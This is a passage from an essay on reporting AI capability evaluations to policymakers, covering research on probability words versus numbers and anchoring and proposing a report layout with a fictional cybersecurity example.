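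If a report does use words, their definitions should match what readers already think they mean. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, asked Americans what probabilities they had in mind when they used the IPCC's phrases in daily life, and set new ranges from the answers. About 40% of Australian and British readers' interpretations of the IPCC's sentences fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own. Scales built this way also performed better than those of the American and British intelligence services. A developer could similarly ask officials what they would expect a "High" model to be able to do, although capabilities are harder to place on one scale than probabilities.

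N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft one of the IPCC's summaries for policymakers, saw no need for change. He told Verma and colleagues that officials from 195 countries had understood the phrases and raised no serious objection. The lack of objections is weak evidence that the officials understood, because people who misread a phrase, as Kennedy did, usually don't know it.

### Numbers for national security officials

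Intelligence agencies have often avoided numbers for fear of false precision, which makes a guess seem more scientific than it is. In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested whether this fear was justified in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017). They recruited 407 officials from two advanced military courses, most of them serving officers, and 3,017 people online.

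In the first experiment, people read invented proposals, such as a mission to rescue hostages in Syria. The same estimates appeared either as phrases ("likely") or as numbers ("65 percent"). People then rated their support for going ahead and their support for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale.

Online participants who saw numbers were less keen to act, by 0.45 points on average, which is the opposite of what we would expect if numbers created a false sense of certainty. The 199 officials on one course judged only the hostage mission. Numbers lowered their average support for it from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised their average support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11.

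The 208 officials on the other course judged three kinds of proposal. Numbers lowered their support by only 0.10 points overall, which could easily be chance. But their support for the same version of the hostage mission fell by 0.92 points, a drop similar to the first group's. So numbers may make officials more cautious about some decisions and not others. Friedman and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra caution came from careful thought or a dislike of acting on numbers.

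The second experiment did find that percentages reduced accuracy, but among people who had to produce estimates. Participants answered 35 questions about foreign affairs, such as how likely it was that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some gave percentages and others chose from seven phrases. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Officials who gave percentages scored 14% worse than those who chose phrases.

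The main reason was overconfidence. Officials' percentages were 26 points away from 50% on average, compared with 19 points for the phrases. The Brier score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Answering 95% instead of 80% improves the score by about 0.04 if the statement is true, but worsens it by about 0.26 if it is false. The higher answer therefore improves the average score only if such statements are true more than 87.5% of the time.

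The phrases themselves may cause part of the gap, since each covered about a seventh of the scale and so prevented very extreme answers. When Friedman and colleagues converted the phrases to numbers in other ways, the gap among officials shrank to between 6% and 11%, and there was no significant difference among the more accurate half of the officials. Training may help the rest. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found that two minutes of training significantly improved performance in a study of 1,894 national security officials.

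These results favour giving numbers to readers of an AI evaluation report, if someone checks the experts who supply them. A project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes one way to check them. Ranges that experts are 90% sure contain the true value may do so only half the time. Researchers ask each expert about quantities whose values are already known, count how often the expert's ranges contain those values, and adjust the expert's other ranges accordingly. If errors follow a normal distribution, a 90% range that contains the true value only half the time needs to be about 2.4 times as wide.

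The researchers tried this on experts' estimates of how well buildings hold heat, and the adjusted ranges were more accurate even for estimates they hadn't used to work out the adjustment. AI developers have no record of catastrophes to check their experts' estimates against, but they have test scores. Before each round of testing, staff could predict a range for each of a new model's scores, and the company could then check how often the actual scores fell within those ranges.

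### Correcting for the list of levels

A percentage can still depend on how many levels the forecaster had in mind, an effect called partition dependence. In *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, Clemen and Ulu used their model of this effect to infer what people's evidence supports from the probabilities they state.

In an invented example, a forecaster's evidence gives the next model an 8% chance of reaching High but not Critical, and a 2% chance of reaching Critical. The forecaster puts a weight λ of 0.7 on this evidence and the other 0.3 on equal shares for each class. An analyst who knows none of these figures asks the forecaster three separate yes-or-no questions. Each question has two classes, so the pull towards equal shares adds 0.3 × 50%, or 15 points, to every answer.

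| Question | Evidence-based probability | Forecaster's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will it reach High or above? | 10% | 22% |
| Will it reach Critical? | 2% | 16.4% |
| Will it reach High but not Critical? | 8% | 20.6% |

Subtracting the second answer from the first cancels the 15 points and leaves 5.6% for High alone. The forecaster's direct answer for High alone was 20.6%, and the 15-point difference is the pull towards equal shares. That pull equals (1 − λ) × 50, so λ is 0.7. Dividing 5.6% by 0.7 gives the forecaster's evidence-based 8%. For Critical, subtracting the 15 points from 16.4% and dividing by 0.7 gives 2%.

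In the paper's experiment, the corrected probabilities showed little or no partition dependence, which the paper calls preliminary evidence that its method works. But real answers are less precise than the ones in this example. If the forecaster had rounded to the nearest 5%, the answers would have been 20%, 15% and 20%, and the same arithmetic would have given Critical a probability of zero.

The questions also overlap, so earlier answers can carry over into later ones. Prava and colleagues found that the amount of bias depended on the order of the questions and whether they appeared on the same page, but careful design did not remove the influence of earlier answers. According to the Grantome report on related work, the researchers found the biases in most people and for most questions.

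Asking for a continuous estimate instead of using levels may be simpler. A forecaster first names the test score that the next model is equally likely to beat or miss, then divides the scores above and below it in the same way. The pull towards equal shares shouldn't distort these answers, because the shares are already equal (0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 50% = 50%).

Suppose the forecaster's median score is 42%, with quartiles at 38% and 46%. If the forecast follows a normal distribution, the chance of a score above a threshold of 50% is about 9%. The analyst can calculate this for any threshold afterwards, so the number of levels in the framework can't influence the forecaster. This advantage follows from the formula, not from a trial. Forecasters could still be overconfident, and their first answer could anchor the others.

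### The recommended layout

An evaluation report should begin with what the developer measured and how uncertain the measurement is, then give the level, and separately state what the level requires. The table lists the elements of this layout. "Direct trial" means researchers tested the same format change on readers, but always on a subject other than AI. "Parallel" means the evidence comes from a similar situation in another field.

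| Element | Bias it addresses | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate and range beside the level | Boundary effect | Direct trials, but of understanding and not of the bias itself |
| Estimate placed before the level | Anchoring | Reasoning alone |
| Distance to the threshold in standard errors | Boundary effect | Reasoning alone |
| Labels that show the ratio between levels | Reading levels as equal steps | Direct trial |
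| No traffic-light colours | Boundary effect | Direct trial with inconsistent results, and parallels |
| Results under a second set of thresholds | Boundary effect and partition dependence | Reasoning, with one discouraging parallel |
| Reviewers' estimates before they see the proposed level | Anchoring | Parallel |
| Trigger stated apart from the description | Compromise effect | Reasoning, with a parallel on wording |

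Showing the range beside the level has the broadest support, from the climate and intelligence trials. Putting the estimate first takes no extra effort but probably won't achieve much alone, since a page break between an anchor and an estimate had little effect in earlier experiments.

Readers can judge from the distance to the threshold how easily chance could have put the model on the other side. Few officials think in standard errors, so the report should add a plain sentence, such as "a repeat of the test could well give the lower level".

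The flood experiment supports labels that show the true ratio between levels, so these labels are worth using whenever a developer can estimate the ratio. A developer that can't estimate it should say so, because an invented ratio would mislead people more than a missing one.

The case against colours is weaker. Proto and colleagues' evidence on coloured matrices was preliminary, although the wildfire maps also suggested that shading can affect decisions. In *Know Your Stripes?*, Dawson, Zhang and colleagues tested the popular "warming stripes", which show a century and a half of global temperatures as blue and red bars. The stripes helped people estimate how much the world had warmed only when they were labelled with dates and temperatures. So a developer who drops the colours and keeps the numbers would probably lose little.

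A second set of thresholds shows whether a model's level depends on exactly where the developer set the first, but readers may not make much use of it. In an experimental betting market, students bought and sold bets on sports results. When the researchers split one range of results into two, the two bets together cost more than the single bet had. The difference lasted for the eight weeks of the experiment, even though the researchers had told each group how the other groups' results were divided. The report should therefore include a sentence on what the second set of thresholds changes.

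For reviewers' independent estimates, the closest parallels are the anchoring experiments on judges and lawyers.

The trigger is separate because people read advice into words. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that phrases such as "unlikely" conveyed implicit recommendations more clearly than they conveyed probabilities, while numbers did the opposite. A rating of "high" may likewise suggest that somebody should act. If the report names the required action on its own line, readers don't have to guess it from the rating. A definite rule also gives a committee less room to settle on the middle option.

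The report should also state whether the model demonstrated the capability, whether the developer couldn't rule it out, or whether the developer only expects it.

### A worked example

Larkfield is a fictional developer, L-4 is its fictional new model, and every number here is invented. Larkfield tests cybersecurity with 200 challenges in breaking into computer systems. A model that solves at least 50% is High, and one that solves at least 80% is Critical. In the usual style, the result might read:

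> Cybersecurity: High. L-4 is our first model to reach this level, and we have applied the required safeguards.

The new layout gives the same result like this:

| Line | L-4, cybersecurity (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| Summary | L-4 solved 54% of our challenges, just over the 50% at which we must restrict access, so only vetted customers can use its cyber features |
| Result | 108 of 200 challenges solved, or 54% (90% range: 48% to 60%) |
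| Distance to thresholds | 1.1 standard errors above High, about 7 below Critical. A repeat of the test could give the lower level |
| Previous model | L-3 solved 47%. Chance could explain the difference |
| Other thresholds | At 45%, L-3 and L-4 would both be High. At 55%, neither would |
| Reviewers' estimates of L-4's true score | Before seeing the proposed level: 49% to 63%, median 56%. After: 54% to 61%, median 57% |
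| Main doubt | Better tools could raise the score |
| Level and basis | High, on the measured score |
| Step to the next level | Our experts think a typical Critical model could cause 20 times the yearly damage of a typical High one (range: 5 to 100 times) |
| Trigger | At a measured score of 50% or more, Larkfield must restrict access to cyber features before release |

The standard error comes from the usual formula for a percentage, √(0.54 × 0.46 / 200), which is about 3.5 points. L-4 is 4 points above the threshold, or 1.1 standard errors. The 7-point gap between L-4 and L-3 has a standard error of about 5 points if the two results are independent. Two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about 16% of the time.

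Someone who saw only the label might think Larkfield had made a leap in dangerous capability. The new layout shows a modest gain that may not be real, and a threshold that happens to fall between the two models. The new layout doesn't weaken the response, since L-4 still needs the safeguards.

The reviewers' line shows that the lowest estimate rose from 49% to 54%, crossing the threshold, after the reviewers saw the proposed level. The committee should ask the reviewer who gave that estimate why it rose. Because the reviewers gave scores instead of choosing levels, the number of levels was less likely to influence them.

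The 90% range accounts only for chance in which challenges L-4 solved. It doesn't account for the possibility that the challenges are easier than real targets, or that attackers would get more out of the model than Larkfield's testers did. Larkfield should therefore not present it as a range for real-world danger.

### Objections to the layout

Many readers want a clear conclusion and will read only one line, so the summary line gives the result, the threshold and the action. The test of impact assessment cards suggests that a shorter format need not make people's recommendations worse. The other lines are for readers who need to check or dispute the conclusion.

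Reporters may still write "High" in the headline, but a number in the summary gives them something more precise to quote. Salmen, Dhami and Fiedler (2021) studied how people retell the uncertainty in official messages about subjects such as public health and the economy. They concluded that people were more likely to retell it accurately when it was expressed in numbers rather than words.

Developers also have an incentive to prefer words to numbers. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024) reports two experiments in which people used words strategically in place of numbers when they wanted to persuade. In one, academic researchers described the size of economic effects to government policymakers. A company with a model to launch has at least as strong a motive to persuade, so regulators have a reason to require the number.

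Laws need a definite trigger so that companies can tell whether they have complied. The layout keeps such a trigger, and Larkfield's rule is as definite as a speed limit. A legislator could also account for uncertainty in the rule, for example by requiring safeguards whenever the upper end of the 90% range reaches 50%. L-3, with a range of 41% to 53%, would then have needed them too. However, this guard band would also restrict some harmless models.

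Experts often can't give a capability a meaningful probability. American intelligence officials raised a similar problem in 2007, when they wrote that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". Evaluators can still use this layout, because they report a measurement, such as the share of challenges solved, and how far off it might be, rather than the probability of a catastrophe.

Some evidence doesn't fit that form. Astra's attack on a browser, for example, was a single demonstration with no success rate. A developer with evidence like this should report what the model did, how long it took, what help it had and which protections were missing, followed by the reviewers' reasons for the level. If the reviewers can't agree on even a wide range, the report should describe their disagreement, because an average would hide it.

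Companies could also use ranges to delay acting by arguing that they need more data. This is a realistic worry, because the officials who saw numbers were more willing to wait. Waiting in a hostage rescue means not launching the mission, but waiting when an AI model is already on sale leaves the danger in place. The trigger should therefore include the safeguards that apply during further testing and a deadline for finishing it.

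A rule based on the upper end of the range would also make delay less attractive. Suppose a model solves 44% of its challenges. If the developer used 50 challenges, the upper end of the 90% range is about 56%, and the safeguards apply. With 400 challenges, it is about 48%, and they don't. To avoid a needless restriction, the developer would have to measure more precisely. It might instead claim more precision than it has, so the framework should fix the formula for the range in advance, and outside testers should be able to recalculate it.
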